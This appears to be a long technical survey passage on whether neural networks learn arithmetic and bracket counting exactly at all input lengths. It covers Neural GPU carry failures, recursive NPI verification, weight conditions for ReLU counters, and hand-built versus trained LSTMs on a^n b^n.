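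The task is easier because the network receives the digits of the two numbers in matching pairs. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) point out that with this input, correct additions form a regular language, which a machine with a fixed number of states (a finite-state automaton) can recognize. The evolved adder is such a machine with two states, carry and no carry. If one number arrives after the other, a fixed number of states is not enough, because the machine has to store the whole first number, however long it is. Kaiser and Sutskever chose this harder version.

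### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU network first writes the whole input into a grid of numbers. It then runs one round of updates for each symbol in the input. In each round, it updates every cell from the cells around it, using the same weights everywhere. The grid and the number of rounds grow with the input, so one set of weights can process numbers of any length.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on about 200,000 random examples of up to 20 bits. The scores below are the percentages of additions with every bit correct. The comparison networks are an LSTM with attention and a recurrent network with an added stack.

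| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The Neural GPU had the same perfect scores on binary multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that it generalizes perfectly "at least as far as we were able to test", and technical limits kept them from testing much beyond 2,000 bits. They picked the network from 729 training runs, of which usually only a few made no errors at that length.

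A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever looked for inputs on which such networks fail (*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, 2016). They trained Neural GPUs that got every digit right in more than 99 percent of random additions, even on numbers much longer than those in training. But the same networks typically failed if a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary places. In decimal addition, most became unreliable after 6 places.

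Adding examples with long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than 20 places, and the networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30. A lucky random seed helped only a little. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50 percent. That length was between 7 and 9 places for 94 percent of the networks. Nearly all the others reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. From this distribution, they roughly estimated that finding a network that could handle carries of 1,000 places would take 200 million training runs.

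Networks that multiplied numbers had similar faults. One multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another trained network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded in this way. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several of them could remove those errors. But all of the networks failed on long carries.

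### Why random tests miss long carries

Random numbers rarely produce long carries, even when the numbers are very long. A carry starts at a position where both numbers have a 1. It continues through each position where exactly one of them has a 1, because that 1 and the incoming carry make 2. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) calls such a run of positions a carry-propagation chain.

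For random bits, the first position of a chain has probability 1/4 and each further one has probability 1/2. The probability that a given block of k positions forms a chain is therefore

1/4 × (1/2)^(k−1) = 1/2^(k+1).

There are n − k + 1 places for such a block in an n-bit addition, so the expected number of chains of length k or more is about n/2^(k+1). Increasing k by 1 halves this number, so it drops from well above 1 to well below 1 within a few positions of k = log2 n. Izsak and Pippenger quote a more exact result by Donald Knuth, that the average length of the longest chain is about log2 n − 0.67 and the probability that it is at least k is close to 1 − e^(−n/2^(k+1)).

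| Bits per number | Average longest chain | Chance of a chain longer than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 2,000 | 10.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.3 | 21 percent |

When random numbers grow from 100 bits to 2,000, they become 20 times longer, but the longest carry grows by only about four places. The carries in a random 2,000-bit addition are therefore usually no longer than those in some of the 20-bit additions that can appear in training. A network that fails exactly when a carry is longer than 20 places would have about a 62 percent chance of getting 1,000 random 2,000-bit additions all correct. The numbers would need about 2.9 million bits before half of random additions contained such a carry.

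The same calculation works for decimal numbers. Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45, which starts a carry, and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1, which passes along an incoming carry. Only about one in 24,000 random 100-digit additions has a carry that travels 7 places or more, so a network that cannot carry that far should still score above 99 percent.

Adding 1 to a number that consists only of 1s exposes the fault in a single test, because the carry must travel through every position. More training or a better architecture does not remove the need for such tests. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, report that all their improved Neural GPUs handle inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1 percent error, but a model with that error rate can still fail on many rare inputs.

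Some later researchers sorted their tests by difficulty. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a test set with at least 500 additions for each carry length up to 20. The transformers learned from additions of up to 10 digits, then from their own answers to problems of up to 19 digits. Those that wrote the sum with the least significant digit first were nearly perfect at every carry length, but those that wrote it in the usual order fell to 80 percent accuracy at 20 carries.

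An adder for small numbers can be tested on every possible pair of inputs. *NCPU* (2026) trained adders that work on a grid and tested them this way. Of 13 adders for 4-bit numbers, 11 were right on all 256 pairs and the other two failed on one pair each. Two adders for 8-bit numbers failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs. The one with 7 failures would pass 10,000 random tests about one time in three. Passing an exhaustive test proves an adder correct, but only for one width, and the number of pairs quadruples with each additional bit. At 32 bits there are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion additions per second.

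### Recursive programs and verification sets

Exhaustive testing can still prove correctness for numbers of every length if every addition breaks down into short situations from a limited set. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) applied this idea to the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), a network that Reed and de Freitas designed to learn programs from examples of their execution.

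In an NPI, an LSTM controls an external scratchpad. For decimal addition, the scratchpad has four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the result. Each row has a pointer to one cell. At every step, the LSTM receives the contents of these four cells, the current subprogram and its arguments. It then chooses the next subprogram to call and whether to return to the one that called the current subprogram. Ordinary code, with no learned parts, moves the pointers and writes the digits. The training data are full traces, which list every call as well as the final sum.

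In the original version, a subprogram named ADD loops over the columns. Each time, it calls one subprogram to add the current column and another to shift the pointers left. The controller's hidden state for ADD persists through the whole loop, so a 5,000-digit addition produces a longer sequence of inputs than any in training. Nobody can say what the LSTM will do on that sequence without running it.

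Cai and colleagues changed the training traces so that ADD processes one column, shifts the pointers and then calls itself. Whenever an NPI calls a subprogram, the controller's hidden state resets to zero. The new call to ADD therefore keeps nothing from the earlier columns except what is on the scratchpad, which includes the carry. Each call takes a fixed number of steps and involves at most two neighbouring columns, so only finitely many different input sequences can occur within a call.

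Cai and colleagues call the set of these sequences V. To construct it, they start from a reference program known to be correct and list every observation the controller could receive when the main subprogram begins. They then follow the reference program step by step, working out the possible observations after each action, until no new cases appear. Finally, they choose a set of actual problems, called the verification set, whose solutions together pass through every sequence in V. They run the trained network on these problems and compare each of its decisions with the reference program's.

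The verification set for addition has 20,181 problems. Two neighbouring columns contain four digits, so there are 10,000 combinations, or 20,000 with and without an incoming carry, which would account for nearly all of the problems. The set assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. According to Cai and colleagues, allowing leading zeros makes the set only slightly larger, and the equal-length condition can also be dropped.

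If the network passes, induction over the steps of a computation proves it correct at every length. The network and the reference program agree at the start because both begin with the same scratchpad. Suppose they have made the same decisions so far on a problem of any length. The network's next decision depends only on the inputs it has received during the current call, because the hidden state was zero when the call began. The reference program would have produced the same inputs, so the sequence belongs to V, and the verification run has already shown that the network decides correctly on it. The network therefore makes the same decision as the reference program, the scratchpad changes in the same way, and the two still agree after this step.

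The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The scratchpad must have unlimited space, and the code that moves the pointers and writes the digits must be correct.
- Every call must start from exactly the same hidden state, and a subprogram that called another must get its own state back afterwards. Some recursive programs also need an unlimited stack for these saved states. ADD does not, because the call to itself is its last action and the old state is no longer needed.
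- V must be complete. For all of the tasks, people established this by reasoning about the program, and a missed case would leave a gap in the proof.
- The reference program must be correct, since the theorem only shows that the network behaves in the same way.

The verification run for this proof uses the network's actual rounded calculations, whereas most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic. The same inputs give the same rounded results on the same machine with the same software. On a different machine the results could differ slightly, but this would matter only where the controller's decision was very close.

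Cai and colleagues also verified bubble sort, quicksort and topological sort in the same way. The first two sort lists. Topological sort orders the points of a directed graph so that every arrow goes from an earlier point to a later one. The test scores for bubble sort and quicksort come from 30 random problems at each size.

| Task | Training traces | Verification set | Non-recursive version in tests | Recursive version in tests |
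|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 20,181 additions | no errors up to 5,000 digits | no errors up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort (modified) | 3, lists of 6 or 7 | 1 list of 10 | 90% at length 6, 6.7% at 8, 0% from 9 | 100% up to length 70 |
| Topological sort | 6, graphs of 5 or 7 points | 73 graphs | no errors up to 120 points | no errors up to 120 points |
| Quicksort | 4, lists of 5 | 1 list of 10 | 100% at length 7, 30% at 20, 0% at 70 | 100% up to length 70 |

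A single list is enough for the sorting tasks because the controller receives only yes-or-no facts, such as whether one value is larger than another or whether a pointer has reached the end. Few sequences of these facts are possible, and sorting one list of 10 numbers produces all of them. In the original bubble sort, the controller received the values themselves, which made V so large that Cai and colleagues changed the design before verifying it.

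For addition and topological sort, the recursive and non-recursive versions performed equally well in tests, but only the recursive versions have been proved correct. With less training data, their test results differed. After training on a single trace of topological sort, the recursive version solved every test graph of up to 70 points, while the non-recursive version solved 6.7 percent of graphs with 5 points and none with 8 or more.

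The recursion has to cover every loop whose length depends on the input. For the original bubble sort, Cai and colleagues also tried traces in which only the outermost of three loops was recursive. The network trained on them correctly sorted 100 percent of lists of length 2, 23 percent of lists of length 3 and none of length 8. The method therefore depends on training traces in which a person has divided the problem into the right pieces. It also requires the number of possible inputs to be small. Cai and colleagues say that it would not work for images of handwritten digits, because there are too many cases to test.

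### Proofs for trained networks since 2025

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove that training can produce exact binary addition with high probability, rather than proving that one finished network is correct. Their networks have two layers of weights, and each training example shows one local rule of addition, such as what to do with a pair of 1s. Two 10-bit numbers take 40 examples. At each step, they average the outputs of many separately trained networks and round the result to 0 or 1. The proof lets the width of the hidden layer go to infinity, where a known theorem gives the average and spread of the outputs that training produces from random starting weights. With enough networks, the rounded averages give the exact sum with high probability.

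But the theorem does not cover all lengths with one set of weights. The size of the input layer depends on the number of bits, so longer numbers require new networks and new training. Real networks also have finite width.

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) aimed to train a single network that works for all lengths. Their controller moves over an unlimited grid of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They trained it on traces of what an expert program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not on the program's internal states or any division into subprograms. After training on 20 binary additions of up to 3 digits, the controller added 3,850-bit numbers, the longest that fit in the GPU's memory, without an error. The researchers relied on tests and did not prove the controller correct for every length. They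 noted that no general procedure can decide whether two such machines always behave alike.

However, a particular machine can still be proved correct without a general procedure. A year later, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gave such proofs. The new binary adder has 891 trainable numbers and learned from 25 traces. It has a matrix A[x] for each symbol x, and reading x changes the hidden state from h to A[x]h. Two more sets of matrices score every possible symbol and move, and the controller picks the highest.

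In tests, such controllers added two 5,000-bit numbers made up entirely of 1s without making an error in any of the 50,070,010 steps. With the Neural GPU's failures in mind, the researchers had included all pairs of numbers that each repeat a single digit. But these pairs do not include adding 1 to a long row of 1s, and none of them contains a long carry chain as defined above. If both numbers consist of 1s, every position creates its own carry, and if one consists of 1s and the other of 0s, no carry starts.

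Papazov and colleagues also constructed a binary adder with 14 internal states, compared with the expert program's 11. It agrees with the expert at every step on all numbers up to the training length but stops too early on some longer ones. Even a complete set of short traces therefore could not determine the right algorithm, and the trained controllers must succeed partly because the training method tends to find solutions that generalize.

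To get a proof, the researchers extracted a finite machine from each trained controller. In one method, they recorded the hidden states from many runs, grouped nearby ones and treated each group as one state. The other method works for controllers whose matrices contain probabilities. Further training pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the researchers then took the most likely option as the rule. The proofs match the states of the extracted machine to the phases of the expert program and show that each transition preserves the match. A program checks the finite list of transitions, and induction extends the result to all lengths. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs and the researchers checked them. The theorems cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, including numbers of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros.

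These theorems are about the extracted machines. To transfer them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need one of two assumptions, depending on the method of extraction. For the grouped states, they assume that no further run would change the machine. In the example they show, it stopped changing after 23 runs, which is evidence but not proof. For the probability-based controllers, they assume that the hidden state always stays within some distance ε of the exact state it stands for. The controller then chooses the right action if

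μ > ε + 2ρ,

where μ is the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other at the exact states, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score.

It is difficult to guarantee that the bound ε holds after any number of steps. The additional training reduced the unwanted probabilities to about 10^-7, and longer training reduced them to the smallest positive numbers the format can store, but not to exactly zero. Small deviations could in principle add up over an unlimited run. The evolved adder does not have this problem because its carry is always exactly 0 or 1, and the recursive NPI avoids it by starting each call from zero. For the controllers of Papazov and colleagues, one can avoid assuming that the bound holds by running the extracted machine instead of the network.

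## Weight conditions for a one-unit counter

Most of the theorems so far each apply to a single finished network, so a new training run needs a new proof. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, proved a theorem about every network of one very small type. Such a network counts brackets correctly at every length if and only if its weights meet three conditions. None of the networks they trained met all three.

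### One ReLU unit and the language it can accept

The hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0:

h_t = max(0, W·u(x_t) + U h_(t−1) + W_b)

Here u(x_t) is the symbol coded as a vector, W holds the input weights, W_b is the bias, and U is the recurrent weight, which multiplies the old state. Since there are only two symbols, the input weights and the bias matter only through two numbers. Let a be the value of W·u(x) + W_b for an opening bracket, and b its value for a closing bracket. (In this section a and b are numbers, not letters in a string.) Then

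- after an opening bracket, h_t = max(0, a + U h_(t−1))
- after a closing bracket, h_t = max(0, b + U h_(t−1))

The network accepts a string if h is 0 at the end.

Such a unit cannot recognize Dyck-1, because h never falls below 0 and a closing bracket that comes too early therefore leaves h at 0. But the unit can accept a looser language that El-Naggar and colleagues call semi-Dyck-1, where every opening bracket has a partner later on but extra closing brackets may appear anywhere. The strings `(())`, `)` and `)()` belong to it, while `(()` and `)(` do not. A correct semi-Dyck-1 counter also makes no mistakes in next-symbol prediction on valid Dyck-1 strings.

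### The three conditions and the proof

El-Naggar and colleagues call these the Counter Indicator Conditions:

- a > 0
- b = −a
- U = 1

These conditions are sufficient because h always equals a times the number of unmatched opening brackets. An opening bracket adds a to h. A closing bracket subtracts a if there is an unmatched opening bracket, and otherwise leaves h at 0. So h is 0 exactly when every opening bracket is matched.

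To show that the conditions are also necessary, El-Naggar and colleagues assume that a network accepts exactly semi-Dyck-1 and work out what this implies for its weights. Let S_n = 1 + U + … + U^(n−1). After n opening brackets, h is aS_n. If m closing brackets follow, with m < n, h becomes aU^m S_n + bS_m. After the nth closing bracket, h is max(0, (aU^n + b)S_n).

*Signs.* The network must reject a single opening bracket, so a > 0. It must accept a single closing bracket, so b ≤ 0. After ((, the state a(1 + U) must also be positive, so U > −1, which makes every S_n positive.

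*U is at most 1.* The network must accept n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets, so aU^n + b ≤ 0 for every n. If U were above 1, U^n would grow without limit and break this inequality.

*U is not below 1.* With n opening brackets and n − 1 closing ones, h must be positive. If U were between −1 and 1, h would approach b/(1 − U) as n grows. For negative b this limit is negative, which is a contradiction. The printed proof treats b = 0 in the same way, but the limit is then 0, which positive numbers can approach. The strings () and (() rule out this case. If b = 0, accepting () requires aU ≤ 0 and rejecting (() requires aU(1 + U) > 0, but no U between −1 and 1 satisfies both.

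*b equals −a.* With U = 1, accepting requires a + b ≤ 0. Rejecting n opening brackets followed by n − 1 closing ones requires na + (n − 1)b > 0. Dividing by n and letting n grow gives a + b ≥ 0, so b = −a.

The last step uses infinitely many strings, and no finite test set could replace them. With a = 1, U = 1 and b = −1.001, the first failure comes only after 1,001 opening brackets and 1,000 closing ones. Moving b closer to −1 can delay it by any amount.

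The theorem lets us check a network at every length by computing a and b from its weights and comparing three numbers. The check is conclusive either way, because a network that misses a condition by any amount is wrong on some string. This assumes exact arithmetic; a later section covers rounding.

The networks in the experiments also have an output layer that computes σ(wh + c), and a result above 0.5 means a bracket is open. A complete check therefore includes two more inequalities, c < 0 and wa + c > 0, which ensure that the result is below 0.5 when h = 0 and above 0.5 for every positive count.

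### The linear version

In a companion paper, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, analysed the same unit without the cut-off at zero:

h_t = Wx_t + U h_(t−1) + W_b

This unit can hold negative counts, and a correct counter's result does not depend on the order of the brackets. The corresponding language is the set of strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, including )(. The network accepts exactly this language if and only if a/b = −1 and U = 1. If these conditions hold, the same induction as for the toy network in the first section shows that h is a times the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

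For necessity, El-Naggar and colleagues use six strings of at most four symbols. Four of them are enough:

- ) must give a nonzero state, so b ≠ 0.
- (( must give a nonzero state, so a(1 + U) ≠ 0.
- must give 0, so b = −Ua.
- (()) must give 0, so (1 + U)(b + U²a) = 0, and hence b = −U²a.

The last two lines give Ua = U²a. Since Ua is not 0, U must be 1, and then b = −a. So if a linear unit handles these four strings correctly in exact arithmetic, it is correct on all strings. It accepts only if h is exactly 0, so these strings reveal even a tiny error. The ReLU unit has no such short test because its cut-off turns every negative value into 0, which hides a decrement that is slightly too large.

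An output layer with a tolerance removes this advantage. If it treats every h below 0.5 as zero, small errors do not affect the output until they grow larger.

### A recurrent weight of 0.999

Suppose a ReLU unit has a = 1 and b = −1, but U is 0.999. At each step it loses a thousandth of its current count. After n opening brackets,

h = 1 + 0.999 + … + 0.999^(n−1) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^n)

The table shows h after n opening brackets, and what happens when closing brackets follow.

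| Opening brackets | h | Closing bracket at which h reaches 0 | Brackets still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.96 | 10th | 0 |
| 100 | 95.2 | 91st | 9 |
| 1,000 | 632.3 | 490th | 510 |

With 10 opening brackets followed by 10 closing ones, the network is right at every step. After the ninth closing bracket, h is 0.90 instead of 1, and the tenth takes it to 0. With 100 of each, the network reports a complete string nine brackets too early. With 1,000 of each, h is already more than a third below the correct count before the first closing bracket. No number of opening brackets can bring h to 1,000.

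If the output layer treats h below 0.5 as zero, the network first fails on 23 opening brackets followed by 22 closing ones, where h is 0.48. In the toy network of the first section, an error of the same size in the decrement caused no failure until about 500 brackets. The error in U causes failure sooner because it lowers h by 0.001 times the count at every step, while an error in the decrement adds only 0.001 per closing bracket.

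This network passes a test on random short strings. The counter loses half a unit when the counts at all the steps since h was last 0 add up to about 500. In a string of 50 symbols, the largest possible total is 625, reached when 25 brackets open and then 25 close. The count averaged 4.3 in El-Naggar and colleagues' test strings of up to 50 symbols, so a 50-symbol string with this average would total only 215. In their 1,000-symbol strings, the count averaged 27, which puts the total far above 500.

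Length alone does not reveal the error either, because the cut-off resets h to exactly 0 and removes the loss whenever a string becomes balanced. For example, the network would handle ()() repeated for a billion symbols correctly.

*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) shows more generally that, in linear recurrent networks with any number of units, the recurrent weight matrix determines how a trained network behaves beyond its training lengths. In a one-unit network this matrix is the single weight U, and the effect of a bracket after j further steps is proportional to U^j. The effect fades if U is below 1 and grows exponentially if U is above 1.

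### What training produced

El-Naggar and colleagues set the weights of one ReLU network by hand, with a = 1, b = −1 and U = 1, and trained others on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The trained networks started from either random or correct weights, and training minimized either squared error or cross-entropy. The scores below are the average percentage of new strings that the networks got right at every step, counting only runs whose loss fell substantially.

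| Starting weights and loss | Runs counted | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 1,000 symbols | Average position of first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no training | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Random, squared error | 12 of 35 | 90.5 | 62.4 | 0.4 | 846 |
| Random, cross-entropy | 6 of 10 | 97.3 | 83.9 | 8.3 | 848 |
| Correct, squared error | 10 of 10 | 94.4 | 76.1 | 1.2 | 905 |
| Correct, cross-entropy | 10 of 10 | 100 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 844 |
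| Correct with trainable bias, squared error | 8 of 10 | 83.6 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 757 |
| Correct with trainable bias, cross-entropy | 7 of 10 | 90.4 | 72.2 | 0.0 | 703 |

The networks that started with correct weights lost them in training. The ten trained with cross-entropy still scored perfectly on inputs of up to 50 symbols, so a test at the training length would not have revealed the change.

A second set of experiments shows that a test on long strings can be very misleading. El-Naggar and colleagues made semi-Dyck-1 data by replacing about half of the opening brackets with closing ones. In strings of 1,000 symbols, this reduced the average highest count from 56 to 7. Five networks trained on such data from random weights, with squared error, got all 100 of the 1,000-symbol semi-Dyck-1 strings right, but they averaged only 3.2 percent on ordinary Dyck-1 strings of the same length.

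One network that started from correct weights passed all 100 Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 symbols after training on semi-Dyck-1 data. But no run in its group got more than seven out of ten "zigzag" strings right. In these strings, blocks of up to 1,000 opening brackets alternate with equally long blocks of closing brackets.

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) reported perfect accuracy for one-unit LSTMs on Dyck-1, but they tested no strings longer than 100 symbols. In the 2022 experiments that the first section used for its LSTM example, El-Naggar and colleagues compared single-unit LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. At 1,000 symbols, the LSTMs and all ten GRUs failed on every string. Of the ten best ReLU networks, one got 4 strings out of 100 right and the others got none. The GRUs made their first mistake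 at about the 472nd symbol on average, and the ReLU networks at about the 872nd.

On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most ReLU networks failed at the last symbol because their decrements were too small and h was still above zero. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets because their decrements grew with the count.

Validation loss, measured on held-out strings of up to 50 symbols, poorly predicted how far a ReLU network could count. In a regression on 60 saved networks of each kind, it explained 9 percent of the variation in the position of the first error for ReLU networks, compared with 51 percent for LSTMs.

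### Why training moves away from correct weights

The losses are not lowest at the correct weights. El-Naggar and colleagues varied U between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and a between 0.98 and 1.02, with b fixed at −1. The network that met the conditions counted furthest, but other points on the grid had lower squared error and lower cross-entropy. Multiplying a and b by a common factor changed these results little.

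On the string (()), a network that violates the weight conditions can have a lower loss than a correct one. The correct network with output weight w = 1 and c = −0.5 has states 1, 2, 1 and 0 and outputs 0.62, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.38. All four outputs are on the right side of 0.5, but the targets are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the cross-entropy (in natural logarithms) adds up to 1.624. Changing U to 1.01 and b to −1.0201 makes the states 1, 2.01, 1.01 and 0. Two outputs move closer to their targets, the other two stay the same, and the loss falls to 1.618. The new network violates two of the conditions and fails on eight opening brackets followed by eight closing ones, where h ends at 0.52. The trained ReLU networks tended to deviate in the same direction, with U above 1 and a decrement larger than the increment.

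A sigmoid output never reaches 0 or 1, so the loss at the correct weights is never zero and gradient descent keeps changing them. The doctoral thesis *What Really Counts* (El-Naggar, 2024) compares this with an output clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At the correct weights, the clipped output equals the target exactly, so the squared error is 0 and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

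El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) made this comparison earlier in *Experiments in Learning Dyck-1 Languages with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the thesis gives the scores. Linear units started with correct weights and were trained on all strings of 2, 4 and 8 symbols to report whether opening brackets outnumbered closing ones. On strings of 50 symbols, they scored 93.3 percent with a sigmoid output and 100 percent with a clipped one. The difference was greater for a larger ReLU network designed to accept the full Dyck-1 language, which scored 48 percent with a sigmoid output, about the same as guessing, and 100 percent with a clipped one.

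Clipping preserves a correct solution but doesn't help much in finding one. From random weights, the linear units with clipped outputs scored from 50 to 100 percent on 50-symbol strings, and the larger networks averaged 54 percent. A likely reason is that a clipped output has zero gradient outside its range, so some wrong answers produce no correction.

If the trained weights are still close to whole numbers, rounding them can restore the conditions. El-Naggar added random noise of up to 0.1 to the correct weights of a linear unit and then trained it with a clipped output. The trained unit scored 54 percent on strings of 4 to 60 symbols, and 100 percent after its weights were rounded to the nearest integers. When a unit was trained with a sigmoid from the correct weights, rounding reduced its score from 68 to 42 percent.

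The mismatch also occurs beyond one-unit networks. Abudy and colleagues evolved correct networks that also got worse under gradient descent, and they conclude that these networks were not even local minima of the losses with L1 or L2 penalties. El-Naggar therefore also tries building the exact counter into the network. The added module stores a whole number that cannot fall below zero. Such a counter has no useful gradient of its own, so training uses an artificial one. Networks with the module performed better than the standard recurrent networks in El-Naggar's thesis.

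## A hand-built LSTM and the trained LSTMs that fall short of it

An LSTM can count without an added counter module if some of its weights are large enough. In 2024, Lan and colleagues set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it is correct on a^n b^n for every n. They then trained thousands of LSTMs of the same size on the same language. The best was correct up to n = 72 and failed at n = 73.

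### How an LSTM counts

An LSTM keeps two vectors between steps. One is the memory, c_t. The other, h_t, is a filtered copy of the memory, which goes to the output layer and back into the network at the next step. The equations are

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g)

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

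h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The products in the last two lines are taken element by element. The sigmoid σ has values between 0 and 1, so i, f and o work as gates. The vector g is a proposed change to the memory, with values between −1 and 1. The input gate i controls how much of g enters the memory, the forget gate f how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate o how much of the memory appears in h.

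Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, pointed out that a memory cell becomes a counter when its gates are at their limits:

| Operation | Input gate i | Forget gate f | Proposed change g |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| leave unchanged | 0 | 1 | any |
| reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

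The network can also compare the counter with zero, because tanh(c) is 0 only if c is 0. With k such cells it can run k counters at once. This lets it recognize a^n b^n c^n, but no number of counters is enough to recognize palindromes.

The recipe needs large weights but not precise ones. A sigmoid's output is almost exactly 1 when its input is large, and making the weight somewhat larger or smaller barely changes it. Weiss and colleagues argue that this makes the counter relatively easy for training to reach and keep.

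A GRU has no such setting. Its new state is a weighted average of its old state and a proposal between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range. If the old state gets full weight, the proposal gets none and the state doesn't change. Weiss and colleagues conclude that a GRU can learn to count up to some limit but not beyond. The GRU they trained on a^n b^n with n up to 100 failed even within its training range, wrongly accepting strings with one b too many for n above 38.

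### The hand-built network

Lan and colleagues built their network this way. It has three inputs (for #, a and b), three memory cells and three outputs. Most of its 108 weights and biases are zero, and nearly all the nonzero ones inside the LSTM cell are 127 or −127. The number 127 is large enough to saturate the gates and takes fewer bits to encode than 128 under the MDL code described earlier.

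A bias of 127 holds all the input and forget gates open at every step. The memory therefore simply adds up the proposed changes. The weights into g are chosen so that # proposes [1, 1, 0], an a proposes [0, 0, 1] and a b proposes [0, 0, −1]. After the initial #, the memory is always

c = [1, 1, number of a's − number of b's].

The output gate masks all but one memory cell at each step. Each of its three units has a bias of −127 and a weight of 254 from one symbol, so its input is 127 if that symbol has just arrived and −127 otherwise. The first cell is visible after #, the second after an a and the third after a b.

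| Symbol just read | Memory | Mask | Hidden vector h | Target probabilities of #, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial # | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | tanh 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
| k-th a | 1, 1, k | 0, 1, 0 | 0, tanh 1, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| k-th b, k < n | 1, 1, n − k | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, tanh(n − k) | 0, 0, 1 |
| n-th b | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The first row gives # a probability of 0.3 because the grammar that generates the data produces the empty string that often.

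There are four phases but only three hidden values, so Lan and colleagues put the outputs for the last phase into the bias of the output layer, which is all that remains when h is zero. The weights for the other phases cancel this bias and add the right values. A softmax then turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The outputs are therefore set to logarithms of the target probabilities. Because 0 has no logarithm, the construction first adds 1/16,383 to every target probability, which gives an impossible symbol a probability of up to 0.00006 instead of 0.

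The proof for all n is the same induction as for the toy counter, once one takes the gates as exactly 0 or 1. The third memory cell starts at 0, rises by exactly 1 for each a and falls by exactly 1 for each b. It is therefore positive after every b except the last, where it is 0, and the other columns follow. (The true value of σ(127) is about 7 × 10^-56 below 1, and a later section deals with gates that are not quite saturated.)

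One step in the printed construction is not exact. The output layer divides by tanh(1), about 0.76, as if every nonzero entry of h had that value, but the third entry is tanh(n − k), which approaches 1 when many b's are still to come. This is harmless because a larger entry pushes the probability of b closer to 1. The largest error in any probability is about 0.00012, where the correct value is 1. The theorem for the evolved network for the same language has a margin of 10^-6, but either margin is small enough to separate legal symbols from illegal ones. In the hand-built network, every legal symbol has a probability of about 0.3 or more.

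As with the evolved networks, a recognizer built from this one must permanently reject a string at its first illegal symbol. If an a follows aab, the mask shows the second memory cell and the network predicts as though the b had not occurred.

### The best of 3,360 training runs

Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs with the same three memory cells and the same output layer. They tried all 3,360 combinations of four training-set sizes, five random seeds, seven regularization settings (none, or L1 or L2 at three strengths each), four dropout rates, three early-stopping rules and two ways of choosing the initial weights. They picked the one with the lowest validation loss.

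The winning LSTM had trained on 950 strings with early stopping but no regularization or dropout. The largest n in its training data was 21, and it was correct for every n up to 72, more than three times as large. From n = 73 on, it accepted illegal strings with one b too few, because it gave the end marker too much probability one step before the end. Its main counting cell had drifted slightly below zero by then.

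The validation set consisted of the strings with n from 22 to 71, so the network failed at a value of n two above the largest in the validation set. This is probably a coincidence, because the validation loss weighted each string by its probability under the grammar. The string with n = 71 got about 40 million times less weight than the one with n = 22, so errors on the longest validation strings would hardly have affected the choice.

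On all strings with n from 1 to 1,500, the trained network had a deterministic accuracy of 77.3 percent, while the hand-built one scored 100 percent. If the trained network had made only one mistake per string from n = 73 on, it would have scored 99.87 percent, so its count must be wrong by much more than one on longer strings. A network that always predicted b after the first b would also have scored 99.87 percent without getting any string completely right, whereas the trained network got 72 of the 1,500 right.

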